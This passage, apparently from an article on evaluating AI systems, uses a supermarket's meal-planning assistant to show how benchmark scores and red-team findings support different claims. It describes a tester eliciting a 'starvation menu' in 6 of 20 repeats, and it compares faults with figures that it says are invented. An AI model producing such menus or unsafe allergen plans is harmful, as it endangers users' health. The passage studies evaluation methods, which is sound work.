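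Schwartz and colleagues note that benchmarks inform minimum standards but rarely define what performance would be adequate in a given setting. A decision-maker can set such a standard without a common scale. She could refuse to release any planner with a reproducible fault that might put someone in hospital, then choose among the rest by benchmark score. This still requires a judgement about what matters most, but it doesn't depend on an invented probability. However, the planner whose testers searched hardest is the most likely to be rejected, so all the planners would need equally thorough testing.

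### A 96% score and a starvation menu

The supermarket's planner avoided the named allergens in 480 of 500 plans. Its tester also got a starvation menu, and the same messages produced one again in 6 of 20 repeats. Both results are correct, and together they support some claims but not others:

| Claim | What the evidence allows |
|---|---|
| About 96% of replies to requests like the 500 avoid the named allergen | Supported, with a 95% interval of roughly 94% to 97.5% |
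| The planner avoids allergens better than its rival, which scored 93% | Supported, but the gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to about six points |
| Version 4.2 can produce a starvation menu | Established by the saved conversation |
| The tester's messages produce one about 30% of the time | Supported, but 20 repeats leave a range of about 12% to 54% |
| About 3% of customers will receive one | Not supported, because customers don't talk like the tester |
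| The rival is safer for people who want a starvation diet | Not supported, because nobody attacked the rival |

To compare the two faults, the supermarket needs to express both in the same unit, such as failures per million ordinary conversations. Suppose its logs show that customers name an allergen in 5% of conversations and argue for an extreme diet in 0.1%. A dietitian reads a random sample of 300 conversations about extreme diets and finds menus below the minimum in 30, or 10%. If the benchmark's requests resemble real ones, the calculation is:

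| Fault | Share of conversations | Failure rate | Failures per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden allergen | 5% | 4% | 2,000 |
| Starvation menu | 0.1% | 10% | 100 |

These invented figures can be compared as frequencies because they now count failures in the same conversations. The allergen fault can kill, and it occurs 20 times as often as the starvation menu, even though the original allergen score sounded reassuring and the menu sounded alarming.

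The supermarket didn't need this calculation to start repairing the starvation fault. But if its engineers can repair only one fault this week, the supermarket needs both the calculation and a doctor's opinion on how badly each fault could hurt someone.
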